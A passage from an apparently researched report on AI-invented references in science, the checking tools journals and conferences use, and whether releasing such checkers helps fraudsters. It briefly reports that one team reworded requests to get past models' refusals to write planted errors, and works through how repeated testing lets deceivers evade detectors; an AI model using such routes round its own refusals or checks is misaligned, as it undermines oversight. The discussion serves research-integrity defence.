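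A failed check can't show intent either. *INSPECT-SR*, a tool for judging whether trials are trustworthy, warns against using it as a diagnostic test for fraud, because honest error can rarely be ruled out. Raw data can be invented too, as shown by the four datasets that passed in Taloni's follow-up.

Rerunning an author's code shows whether the published numbers follow from the data file. This can take little effort if the code works, but somebody has to install the right software and sort out missing files. Bramley judged that more than half of the 68 trials could in principle be reproduced, but did not have the resources to try. Rerunning code reveals more in computer science, where the experiment itself often runs on a computer, so a reviewer can repeat the experiment as well as the analysis, unless it involved spending millions of dollars to train a model. Many economics journals require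 authors to share their code and data.

Trial registration costs much less. Researchers enter their plans in a public registry before they recruit patients, and readers can later compare the plan with the paper. Registration is routine for clinical trials but rare in laboratory science. Of the 209 trials that Bramley and colleagues examined, 93% were registered in advance, but only 79% had an adequately registered main outcome and only 5% an adequately registered analysis plan. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a project that compared 67 trials in leading journals with their plans and found an average of 5.4 unannounced new outcomes per trial. A registry entry can expose such changes, but it doesn't prove that any patients took part, since a forger can register an imaginary trial.

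Instrument records are harder to fake convincingly. A microscope or DNA sequencer can save raw signals, settings and times, and a forger would have to make these agree with one another and with the laboratory's other records. The files take up storage space, and only someone who knows the machine can check them. Genomics and structural biology have public archives for much of their data, and large physics and astronomy projects keep extensive records. Interviews and many bedside measurements leave no such files, although a hospital may have consent forms, pharmacy records and laboratory results. A journal usually can't inspect these documents, so it relies on the hospital or a regulator.

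Replication, in which other researchers repeat the experiment, can cost as much as the original study. It may be fairly quick for a simple chemical reaction, but repeating a ten-year trial would take another ten years, and nobody can rerun an earthquake or an election. A failed replication is weak evidence of fraud, because many honest results fail to replicate. A successful one does not prove that the first team did the work, because an invented result can be correct, as when someone makes up a trial of a drug that does lower blood pressure.

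## What do journals, repositories and conferences do with these tools?

A checking tool protects the scientific record only if somebody runs it and acts on the result. So far, most invented references have got past everyone who might have stopped them.

Zhao and colleagues applied their excess method to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and compared the result with accepted papers. They estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv were in manuscripts that passed moderation. The moderators are volunteers who judge whether a paper is of scholarly interest, and they aren't expected to check every reference. They still do better than chance, since the estimates imply that the rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all references but 21% of the invented ones.

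Reviewers and editors rarely remove invented references from the papers they publish. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The sample leaves out papers turned down because of their references, so the figure doesn't measure how many bad papers journals reject. A journal's prestige is a poor guide to whether its references are real. The most influential tenth of journals had clearly lower rates of hallucinated references and the least influential tenth clearly higher ones, but there was no consistent trend in between.

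Publishers rarely correct fake references after publication. In February 2026, Topaz's group looked up the 2,810 papers from its Lancet audit in the Retraction Watch Database and other sources. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% remained uncorrected. Among the other 1.6%, about 45 papers, none of the retractions or corrections addressed fake references, according to *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). Many publishers may not have known about the fake references, since the audit did not appear until May and some of the papers were only weeks old at the time of the check. But the 2,810 papers include 79 systematic reviews and 28 clinical trial studies, which can influence how doctors treat patients.

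### Bans and rejections

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. According to 404 Media, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote that clear evidence of unchecked output means "we can't trust anything in the paper". Such evidence includes invented references and remarks left by the model, such as an instruction to replace a table's figures with real ones. After the ban, authors have to get new papers accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before arXiv will take them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this condition depends on the reason for the suspension and typically ends after three papers.

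arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers. It typically holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. If someone added a name without permission, arXiv would generally refer the case to the person's institution. It would not suspend a physics collaboration of several thousand people over one bad paper, but would leave the collaboration to find and punish whoever posted it.

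Other arXiv rules address the volume of submissions, which nearly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Gault (2026). Since January, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. In October arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month. It still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is little evidence of the limit's effect, but a limit per author can't stop growth that comes from more people submitting.

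The ACL conference on language processing went further in 2026 and rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted. An automated system flagged possible problems in the final versions, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed that the papers contained references that did not exist. ACL says it makes no difference whether a person or a language model wrote the false reference. ACL therefore doesn't have to prove that anyone used AI, but an author who copied a bad entry from a database gets the same penalty as one who pasted in a chatbot's list.

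NeurIPS makes authors responsible for verifying their citations, and warns reviewers that their own submissions could be rejected if they seriously misuse language models. Such rules are hard to enforce. The detection company Pangram classed 21% of the 2026 reviews at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, as entirely AI-generated. Jayaram and colleagues say these reviews broke the conference's policies.

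Publishers have said less about what they do. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts with suspect references back to the author, and usually rejects them if the problem affects more than a small proportion of the citations or the manuscript's integrity. PLOS was still "exploring options" for screening all its journals. It does not automatically treat invented references as misconduct, and leaves universities to judge intent. Five other large publishers did not reply by Retraction Watch's short deadline.

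### An AI review for every paper

The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence has run the largest experiment. For its 2026 meeting, every main-track paper that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under a dollar each. It examined each paper in five stages, including one that could run code to test the mathematics and another that could search the web for related work. It then criticised and revised its own draft.

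In a voluntary survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was for identifying technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and dwelt more on minor issues. Only about 2,000 of the 5,834 responses concerned AI reviews, and Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

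The team also planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system caught 64% of them, while a single request to the same kind of model caught 43%. In the survey, only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said an AI review had changed their view of a paper. Neither the survey nor the test shows whether the conference accepted fewer flawed papers.

### Checking before submission

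Jayaram and colleagues built Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which did well at finding known errors in published proofs. They offered it to authors submitting to STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, in November 2025, and to ICML, a machine-learning conference, in January 2026. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions days or weeks before the deadlines, and only the authors saw the results.

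| What authors said about the tool | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| It found a significant theory error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Its feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| It was very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| It led them to run new experiments | No figure | 31% |

One author said the team had missed an "embarrassingly simple bug" for months, and that fixing it meant changing or adding seven or eight pages. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that ICML has a higher share of theory errors because it is not a theory conference and its mathematics is less rigorous. STOC's referees rarely check a whole proof, so some of the errors found there would probably have been published.

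Authors chose whether to answer the survey, and there was fewer than one response for every five submissions. Authors whose serious errors the tool had caught may have been more likely to reply. Even on the cautious assumption that nobody who skipped the survey had a serious theory error, the reported errors would affect about 270 papers, or 6% of the total, if each response concerned a different paper.

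Many respondents found the tool helpful but did not call its feedback mostly factual. An author who knows the proof can quickly dismiss a mistaken objection and use the rest of the feedback, but a referee new to the paper may not be able to. These results are therefore a poor guide to how well the tool would work in peer review. NeurIPS also offered the tool to its authors in 2026 and says that reviewers will not see the feedback.

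### Who bears the cost of mistakes?

The main risk of these tools for honest authors is a false accusation. ACL reduced this risk by having experts confirm every missing reference. Proving that a cited work exists is also much easier than proving that a machine did not write the paper. Rock-Torcivia cites a study in which AI detectors misclassified over half of the writing samples by non-native English speakers. In 2026 NeurIPS required people to write most of the text in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. It then said it would ask for evidence of substantial human engagement in 123 submissions (12.7%), which risked rejection without it. Asking first is fairer than rejecting at once, but an author who keeps no drafts may have little to show.

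Even accurate checks will affect newcomers more, because less experienced authors cite invented works more often. Other requirements can burden even careful newcomers. A new researcher may not know anyone who can endorse them on arXiv, and a requirement of three peer-reviewed papers is easier to meet in a large, well-funded group.

Authors who cite work outside the main indexes also face more false alarms. Zhao and colleagues warn that their program may fail to match references to niche venues. A historian of science who cites Hungarian journals from the 1930s could get a dozen warnings, while a machine-learning researcher with an equally accurate list gets none. Journals could reduce the unfairness by asking authors about references marked "not found" and setting no automatic limit on the number of such references.

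Reviewers may also rely on a tool too much. AAAI respondents worried that AI reviews could mislead reviewers and, over time, weaken their skills. Jayaram and colleagues warn that reviewers who use AI secretly may, to avoid embarrassment, defend a criticism even after an author shows it is wrong. Most committee members in the AAAI survey said the AI review had not changed their evaluation, but people are not always aware of what has influenced them. A NeurIPS experiment should provide better evidence by randomly assigning participating reviewers to work on each paper without AI, with a language model and little guidance, or with a language model and more structured guidance.

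### How severe should the penalty be?

Part of the dispute comes from treating the retraction of a paper and a ban on its author as one decision. David Resnik argues that a minor false reference should not lead to retraction, because his concern is whether the findings still stand. Dietterich argues that authors who did not check their references probably did not check anything else. A journal could accept both arguments by correcting a sound paper and checking the author's next one more closely.

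Anna Abalkina, who studies research integrity at the Free University of Berlin, supports arXiv's ban as a measure against paper mills, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). But a mill can run a reference checker before it sells a paper, so the ban may mostly catch careless authors. It could still be worthwhile, because they probably produce most of the invented references and a year's suspension gives them a strong reason to check their work.

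Reese Richardson doubts that arXiv can enforce the rule. Thousands of its manuscripts each year may contain invented references, and staff would have to judge every case and answer appeals. If they pursue only a few, the threat becomes a weak deterrent. For example, an author with a 2% chance of a one-year ban loses about a week on average. A critic told Nature that banned researchers will carry on elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this is no reason for arXiv to host their work, and that platforms need to act together.

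Diomidis Spinellis is the software engineer whose name a dubious journal had put on an article. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, he first suggests that authors embed in each paper the official record for every cited work that has a DOI (Spinellis, 2026). A program could compare these records with the registration agency's copies, and people would need to check only the references without a DOI. He accepts that this check can't show whether a source supports the claim it is cited for.

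Spinellis then questions whether papers need so many references, pointing out that Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity cited nothing. A long reference list used to suggest that an author had read the literature, because it took work to compile. Now a chatbot can produce one in seconds, so its length is little evidence of scholarship, and Spinellis thinks better checking would only make long lists more convincing. He wants conferences to require fewer references, each tied to a specific claim, and to replace the usual survey of related work with an archived record of an AI-assisted literature search.

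The proposal makes most sense for decorative references, which a paper could lose without harm. It would also help claim verification, since a tool that can check only a dozen cited statements would cover a larger share of a shorter list. But it suits some fields much better than others. Readers of a new drug trial need to know what earlier trials found, and a systematic review can't drop the studies that make up its data.

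### Who should pay?

At RefChecker's four cents per paper, arXiv could have screened all 42,000 of its October submissions for less than $1,700. Staff time would cost far more, and the amount depends on the tool's accuracy. If each paper has 40 references and each false alarm takes five minutes to resolve, a tool that wrongly flags 5% of valid references would create about 7,000 hours of work a month, enough for more than 40 full-time employees. A tool that wrongly flags 0.1% would create about 140 hours, which one person could handle.

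Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv has plenty of possible tools, but that testing and deploying them takes a lot of work and they soon go out of date as AI and its users change.

For now, AI companies pay some of the cost. OpenAI donated the computing credits for AAAI's reviews, and Google provided its tool free to STOC and ICML authors. This support has let conferences try the tools quickly, but it leaves them dependent on sponsors that can withdraw and that also sell the models many authors write with. Charging authors per check would be hardest on those without grants. Journals that collect publication fees have the best case for covering the cost themselves, because checking references is part of the service they charge for. arXiv collects no such fees, so a shared checking service funded by the universities and research funders that rely on preprints would suit it better.

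## Does releasing a checking tool also help people who write false claims?

Warnings that help honest authors fix errors can also help dishonest authors hide signs of fabrication. Suppose a pressure group has invented a trial that links a food additive to liver damage. A checking tool flags that 14 of 60 patients is 23%, not the 32% given in the abstract. The group corrects the percentage, which removes a clue that the trial is fake.

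People who build detectors for deepfakes (realistic images, audio and video made with AI) faced this problem earlier, because a detector becomes easier to evade as more people get access to it. For *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) consulted ten experts from news organisations, technology companies and human rights work. They found no approach that was best in every case, partly because the people who misuse deepfakes range from teenage bullies to intelligence agencies.

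### What a developer can release

A developer can let people use the tool, publish its code, or publish the papers with planted errors that researchers use to test it.

If the tool runs as an online service, an author uploads a draft and gets back a list of warnings. An honest author uses the list to fix the draft, and a dishonest one can do the same while also learning whether it would pass. But the developer can see how many drafts each person uploads, and can limit the number or close an account.

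Publishing the code gives up this control, because anyone can then run a copy in private as often as they like. In return, outsiders can look for faults, and journals can adapt the tool to their own field. How much the code helps a deceiver depends on the kind of tool. Some detectors are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on weights, the numbers they learn in training. Leibowicz and colleagues warn that a skilled opponent who has the weights can build a generator that the detector misses. Someone with only a description of the design would need data and computing power to recreate the detector. Publishing a reference checker's code reveals less, because the checker looks works up in databases that anyone can search.

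Datasets of planted errors let researchers compare tools fairly, but they also show which errors the tools miss. *FLAWS* is in effect a public collection of hard-to-spot mistakes, because the team kept an error only if the model that wrote it then failed to find it. Some models occasionally refused to write the errors, so the team reworded its requests to reduce the refusals. The collection might help someone who wanted to "prove" a false theorem. It would be much less useful for inventing a trial, because made-up numbers can support a false conclusion without any mistake in the reasoning.

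Kim and colleagues advise against using HALLMARK, their collection of real and false references, to train programs that invent citations or to produce convincing fakes. This is only a request, because the collection's MIT licence allows almost any use. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) considers whether its detailed list of error types could help people fake references. It judges the risk low because these patterns are already widely known and its own software corrects them. The first reason is convincing, since chatbots produce such references without being asked, but the second holds only if people use the software.

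### What five tries are worth

Suppose a journal runs a public tool that catches 70% of false drafts. (All the rates in this example are hypothetical.) An author who can't use the tool has a 30% chance of getting a false draft past it. An author with access can write five versions, test them all and submit one that passes. If the verdicts on the five versions are independent of one another:

chance that at least one version passes = 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

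Suppose the journal also runs a withheld tool, which no author can use and which catches 60% of false drafts. If the two tools make independent mistakes, the withheld one lets through 40% of the false drafts that pass the public one.

| | Journal runs only the public tool | Journal also runs the withheld tool |
|---|---|---|
| Author without access to the public tool | 30% | 12% |
| Author who tests five versions | 83% | 33% |

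Access to the public tool makes the deceiver nearly three times as likely to succeed in both columns. The withheld tool more than offsets this in the first row and almost offsets it in the second, where the chance of success is 33%, close to the original 30%. Part of that benefit comes from having another tool, and part from keeping it secret. If the deceiver could test on both tools, each version would have a 12% chance of passing both, and the chance that at least one of the five passes both would be 47% (1 − 0.88⁵). Secrecy therefore lowers the chance of success from 47% to 33%.

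Leibowicz and colleagues apply similar reasoning to deepfakes. They write that if anyone can query a detector without limit, even one that is 99.9% accurate will fail after an average of 1,000 variations.

### How realistic are these numbers?

Five versions of the same false paper are rarely independent. If they all report the same arithmetically impossible average, a tool that catches the error in one will catch it in all five. Suppose that 40% of false papers have a flaw the tool always catches, and that it has an independent 50% chance of catching each version of the rest. The tool catches 70% of single drafts, and an author who tests five versions gets at least one past it 58% of the time. If all five versions were independent, the author would succeed 83% of the time.

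The 83% also assumes that the journal's run gives the same verdict as the author's. A database lookup usually will, but a language model may not. In the extreme case, each run has an independent 70% chance of catching any false draft, so a draft that passes at home is no more likely to pass at the journal. The author's chance of getting past the journal's check would then be 30%, however many versions they had tested.

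The assumption about the withheld tool, by contrast, makes the deceiver's chances look too low. Zubeldia and colleagues measured how far AI reviewers agreed in finding planted errors in astrophysics papers. On their scale, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Agreement between their own tool, Skepthical, and the agent Claude Code was about 0.04 for errors in citations and for errors in numbers, but 0.27 for all errors together. The highest agreement, 0.54, was between a reviewer hosted at Stanford and three general-purpose models, counted together, that had received a one-sentence request. If the two tools in the example agreed at a level of 0.27, the deceiver's chances in the second column would rise from 12% to 18% and from 33% to 50%. At 0.54, they would be 24% and 67%. A secret tool that works much like the public one therefore gives little protection.

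Fixing an error that a checking tool finds sometimes removes the false claim too. If a tool warns that a study in mice can't support a claim about patients, the simplest fix is to limit the claim to mice, which makes the paper more accurate whatever the author intended. But correcting a percentage in an invented trial only makes the trial look more careful.

Checking a paper's text can't reveal whether anyone collected the data, so testing a draft doesn't help a deceiver hide that the data were never collected. It can help them find the careless slips that give forgeries away, such as the distance to Petrograd in the forged Ottoman election paper. The forger could have asked Claude to look for slips before the editor, Mark Koyama, did. This is a good reason to worry that deceivers will use checkers to refine false papers, but a developer would gain little by withholding a specialised checker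 when a general-purpose chatbot can do part of the job.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from eye studies invented by Andrea Taloni's team. When the team set out to avoid signs of fabrication, the share of statistical tests that found such signs fell from 34% to 4.6%. The team knew the tests well, and the tests checked data rather than text, so the result may not apply to a fraudster using a text checker. But it suggests that revising a fabrication to avoid detection can work well when the author understands the test.

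### Has anyone done it?

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which someone used a checking tool to refine false science, though fraudsters do adapt to checks in general. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), on unreliable papers in data visualisation research, says that authors reusing images and altering them slightly to avoid detection is "largely documented". Notman's article in Chemistry World quotes Shilpi Mehra, who leads research integrity at the software company Cactus Communications, as saying that paper mills are "constantly keeping one step ahead of publishers". Neither source shows that anyone ran drafts through a checker before submitting them.

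The lack of cases is weak evidence that nobody does this, because a well-refined paper would raise no warnings and a program that runs on the author's own computer may leave no record visible to others. Still, the known forgeries suggest that many deceivers don't bother. Koyama's forger had access to chatbots that could have found the variable that exposed the forgery, but either didn't ask them or didn't act on the answer.

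### The case for openness

Outsiders were able to test reference checkers and found that some flag about half of all sound references. Shi and colleagues complain that many checkers are closed, so nobody can reproduce the accuracy their developers report. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) makes the same complaint and offers an open test set, which includes 807 citations from papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected for fabricated references. Outside testing matters most to the honest authors whom a bad tool would wrongly accuse.

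A supporter of restriction can reply that an auditor needs access but the public doesn't. Zubeldia and colleagues, for example, tested the Stanford reviewer through its website without knowing how it worked inside. But without that knowledge, an auditor can count mistakes but not explain them. An auditor who needs the developer's permission may also hesitate to publish bad results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raises this risk about early access to language models and proposes that a neutral board decide who gets access.

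Open tools also reach people who can't pay for closed ones. Arturo reports that some audience members at a 2024 Council of Science Editors meeting worried that smaller publishers could not afford paper-mill checks or the staff to follow them up. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026), the paper on Sakai and colleagues' free checker, presents open release as a way to spare authors accidental rejections and save reviewers work. *sciwrite-lint* describes a program that runs entirely on the user's own machine, so reviewers can use it without uploading an unpublished manuscript to a public service, which may breach confidentiality.

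Publishers can meet some of these needs without making a tool public. The STM Integrity Hub, a shared screening service, gives publishers access to technology from large companies such as Elsevier and from small suppliers, according to Chris Graf of Springer Nature, who chairs its governing board (Times Higher Education, *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit*). But this arrangement is for publishers, not for authors who want to check a paper before submission or readers who doubt a published one.

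Honest users also far outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose 10,000 authors use an error finder and 100 of them are deceivers. Judging by authors' reports, at least 6% of the papers at the two conferences that offered Google's Paper Assistant Tool had a serious error in the theory. At that rate, the error finder would help 594 of the 9,900 honest authors. If it raised the deceivers' success rate from 30% to 83%, 53 more false papers would get through. Releasing it would do more good than harm unless each of those false papers did over 11 times the damage that correcting one error prevents.

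Releasing a checking tool might help some people who write false claims. Even a few of them could produce many false drafts, since a paper mill can submit hundreds of papers. The balance of benefit and harm depends on the field. A false drug trial could harm patients, while an error in a machine-learning proof may harm nobody, so a tool for checking proofs is much safer to release than one for checking clinical data.

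Some open tools check papers that are already published. In 2021 Guillaume Cabanac released the Problematic Paper Screener, which searches 130 million papers for signs of fraud, such as odd synonyms for standard terms. It posts the most suspicious ones on a public spreadsheet, and volunteers check them by hand. Notman reports that journals have retracted more than 3,000 papers at the group's request. A paper mill can learn from the spreadsheet and write its next paper differently, but it can't revise the papers it has already sold.

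### The case for restriction

Publishers who screen for paper mills mostly keep their methods secret. According to STM (2026), the trade association that runs the Integrity Hub, the service screens 200,000 papers a month with 20 independent tools and intercepts about 1,000 suspected paper-mill products. Arturo reports that when audience members at the 2024 meeting asked what signals the hub looks for, the speakers said these would stay confidential. The editors who use the tools don't learn the details either.

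Whether releasing a checking tool helps people who write false claims depends on whether checking is more like computer security or fraud investigation. Many computer security researchers favor publishing weaknesses so that developers can fix them. Leibowicz and colleagues point out that fraud prevention has often relied on a period of secrecy instead. If a paper mill reuses a phrase, investigators can use it as a clue only until the mill finds out and changes it. Finding another clue could take them far longer than it takes the mill to change the phrase.

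Secret checks, however, are hard to challenge. According to Knowledgespeak's *Frontiers study highlights detection gaps in papermill screening*, the publisher Frontiers ran three paper-mill detectors on more than 37,000 submissions to six of its journals, and the detectors flagged between 10% and 27% of the submissions. At least one detector must have been wrong about thousands of papers. If a secret tool wrongly flags a paper, its author can't see what to correct.

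Human investigation can reduce this problem. The publisher PLOS used the hub's check for papers submitted to more than one journal at once and received 209 warnings in four and a half months. Staff investigated each one, dismissed the false alarms and rejected 150 papers. No author successfully appealed. But duplicate submission is easy to prove, because another publisher has the same manuscript. PLOS also rejected 75% of the papers that the hub's paper-mill checker had flagged, which is less informative because journals reject many honest papers too.

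Secrets also leak, and each publisher that joins the hub adds people who might reveal one. The hub has grown from about 15 publishers in its pilot to more than 50. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before releasing the model itself, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Even without a leak, a paper mill learns from a rejection that something in the paper looked wrong. It learns far more slowly this way than it would from a public tool. A journal can slow it down further by withholding its reasons, but that also withholds them from honest authors.

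An open checker can also cause trouble even when no one intends to deceive. Jayaram and colleagues warn that Google's tool may make weak papers look stronger than they are by removing their obvious faults. Reviewers often treat sloppy arithmetic as a sign that the research was sloppy too. If authors fix the arithmetic first, reviewers lose that clue and have to spend more effort judging the substance.

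### Three earlier releases

Researchers' earlier arguments about release were mostly about models that write falsehoods rather than tools that catch them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse, and it wanted time to study the risks and prepare for misuse. OpenAI released the other versions over the next nine months, and in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) it reported "minimal evidence of misuse so far".

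This result has several possible explanations. The fears may have been exaggerated, the delay may have helped, or people may have misused the model without anyone noticing. GPT-2 also wrote poorly by later standards, so its record is weak evidence of what people do with better models.

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) argued for releasing Grover, a model meant to be dangerous. Grover could write an article from a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism". Human raters gave propaganda written by people an average trustworthiness score of 2.19 out of 3, compared with 2.42 for Grover's rewritten versions. But Grover was also the best detector of its own articles, distinguishing them from human-written news with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best detectors built on other models.

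Training the largest version of Grover cost about $25,000, plus $10,000 to gather the data. Zellers and colleagues reasoned that a determined propagandist could afford this, so keeping Grover private would mainly deprive defenders of a good detector. They released the models to researchers.

"Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced the fake-news generator and detector Grover, was right that secrecy would not hold back the technology. Within a few years, anyone could use far better models for free. The paper's case for Grover as a defence has held up less well. Even in its own tests, accuracy fell below 81% when the model writing the articles was larger than the one judging them, and detectors still struggle with text from some newer models. Grover also detected whether text was machine-written, not whether it was false. The case for releasing Grover doesn't apply to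 reference checkers, because releasing a program that forges citations would not make a database lookup more accurate.

Meta released Galactica, a science model, in November 2022. The model invented references, sometimes attributing nonexistent papers to real scientists. One researcher interviewed for *Scientists' Perspectives on the Potential for Generative AI in their Fields* (2023) recalled it generating the claim that earthquakes were the most powerful force in the solar system. Meta took down the public demo within 72 hours, according to *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023).

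Meta had also made the model itself open-source, according to the original abstract, which *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review* (2024) reprints. Closing the website protected casual users, who might have believed the model by accident, but it couldn't remove the copies other people had downloaded. A developer who regretted releasing a checker would face the same problem, because withdrawing the online service would mainly affect honest users.

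### Who can use the tools now

Access to the current tools and datasets varies widely.

| Tool or dataset | Who can use it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| *FLAWS*: planted errors and code | Anyone | None |
| Skepthical's benchmark: planted errors, test code and grading records | Anyone | None |
| HALLMARK: real and false references | Anyone | About 450 of 2,526 references withheld |
| Program described in *sciwrite-lint* | Anyone, on their own computer | None |
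| CiteAudit's web version | Anyone with an email address | 500 references a day |
| Google's Paper Assistant Tool | Authors submitting to participating conferences | One run per manuscript at STOC and ICML |
| STM Integrity Hub | Publishers | Signals kept secret, even from users |

CiteAudit's daily limit on reference checks would hardly slow down someone writing false claims. At 40 references per paper, an author could check 12 drafts a day, and The Decoder reports that users who need more can connect their own paid Google Gemini account. The limit is probably there to control costs.

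Zubeldia and colleagues name "adversarial gaming of known weaknesses" as one of three risks of using tools like theirs on a large scale. They published detailed results anyway, including that Skepthical missed more than half of the misrepresented citations in astrophysics. That information could help someone get false claims past the tool, but it could also keep an editor from trusting the tool too much. The main text of *FLAWS* doesn't discuss misuse.

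Sakai and colleagues were more concerned about fairness to authors. They published a list of the conference papers in which they had found invented references, so that others could check their work, but left out the titles and authors' names. They also stressed that they were not accusing anyone of misconduct.

### Middle courses

A developer can limit how often each author uses a tool, but even a single test is useful to someone writing false claims. In the example above, an author who tests one draft can submit it if it passes, and otherwise submit a new, untested version. This raises the chance of success from 30% to 51%. Google's limit of one run also prevented honest authors from checking whether their repairs had worked. But the limit applied to each conference submission, and extra submissions are harder to create than extra email addresses.

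A developer who logs who tested what could notice unusual use and withdraw access, as Leibowicz and colleagues suggest for deepfake detectors. Many honest authors also test draft after draft, so a long log doesn't prove misuse by itself. Logs could be more useful after a paper turns out to be false. Investigators struggle to tell deceit from carelessness, and a log might show that a tool had warned the author about an invented reference before submission. But somebody would have to store unpublished manuscripts, or at least the warnings about them. Logs also can't cover programs that people run on their own computers.

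Kim and colleagues kept part of the HALLMARK test set hidden so that developers can't tune their tools to the answers. This keeps the reported accuracy reliable, which helps journals choose a tool, but it doesn't stop a deceiver from testing drafts on the tool a journal chooses.

Running several tools makes it harder for people who write false claims to prepare for all of them, especially if some are secret, but it also adds false alarms. If each of 20 independent tools wrongly flagged 1% of sound papers, about 18% of sound papers would be flagged at least once. The Integrity Hub intercepts only about 0.5% of what it screens, so editors evidently don't act on every warning.

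Leibowicz and colleagues recommend giving many people a weaker detector and reserving the strongest for a few trusted groups. Cactus Communications similarly offers two versions of its tool. The one for authors, used at nearly 1,000 journals, checks simple matters such as language and missing statements, while the one for editors examines 25 features of a paper for signs of fraud. This division suits science well, because honest authors need to know whether a reference is missing or a sum is wrong, but not whether their paper resembles a paper mill's. This is a reason to release reference checkers and error finders openly and to keep the signs that identify paper mills secret, provided that independent auditors can test the secret tools and accused authors can appeal to a person.

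A journal could also test a new detector on manuscripts it already holds before telling anyone about it. Those authors would have had no chance to prepare, and the journal would learn how often the tool is right. The developer could then publish the detector. OpenAI also delayed the full release of GPT-2 by publishing it in stages, but this delay would have a clearer purpose.

Requests for evidence lose the least effectiveness when made public. A journal can announce that it will ask for patient records from every trial, because advance notice doesn't help an author produce real records for patients who don't exist. A forger could still invent the records, but that takes far more work than rewording a draft.
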